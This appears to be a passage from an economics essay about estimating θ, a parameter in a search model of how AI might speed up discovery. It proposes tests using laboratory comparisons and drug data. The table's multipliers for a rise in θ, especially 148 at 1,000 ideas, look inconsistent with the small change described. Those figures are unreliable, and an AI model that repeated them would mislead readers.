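To measure θ, an economist has to know how the number of discoveries a researcher makes changes with the number of ideas that researcher can use. None of the AI evidence shows this. A list of famous proofs doesn't include the number of attempts or the computing power they used. Loss measures a model's quality rather than a number of discoveries, and GDP depends on much besides research.

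All of these measures could also improve while θ stays at zero, because AI can instead add researchers (L), make every search more productive (β) or give access to more ideas (φ).

A higher θ would leave a distinctive pattern, because it helps most where researchers have many ideas to combine. The following table compares a 44 percent rise in β with a rise in θ from 0 to 0.01, using the search model's formula:

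| Ideas a researcher can use | Discoveries multiply by, if β rises | Discoveries multiply by, if θ rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 148 |

To tell the two changes apart, a study would have to compare laboratories or fields with small and large pools of ideas, while holding the number of tests and the computing power constant. A study only of laboratories with 100 usable ideas could not separate them.

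Teng's drug data suggest a way to do this. The figure of 1.07 describes the years before modern AI, so the same calculation for drugs from the 2020s would show whether firms that know more chemistry now have a larger advantage. The figure would be about 1.6 if x had risen to 1, and 2.3 if x had risen to 2. A single rise could be temporary, however. For growth to explode, the figure would have to keep rising as the pool of known ingredients grew, whereas in Jones's steady state it would level off.

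Even this test might detect the change late. With two estimates as precise as Teng's, the figure would have to rise from 1.07 to about 1.3 before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A figure of 1.3 corresponds to an x of about 0.55. The search model would reach its singularity 57 years later if the whole economy were growing at 2 percent a year and had the same x, a constant θ, full access to knowledge and a fixed number of researchers.
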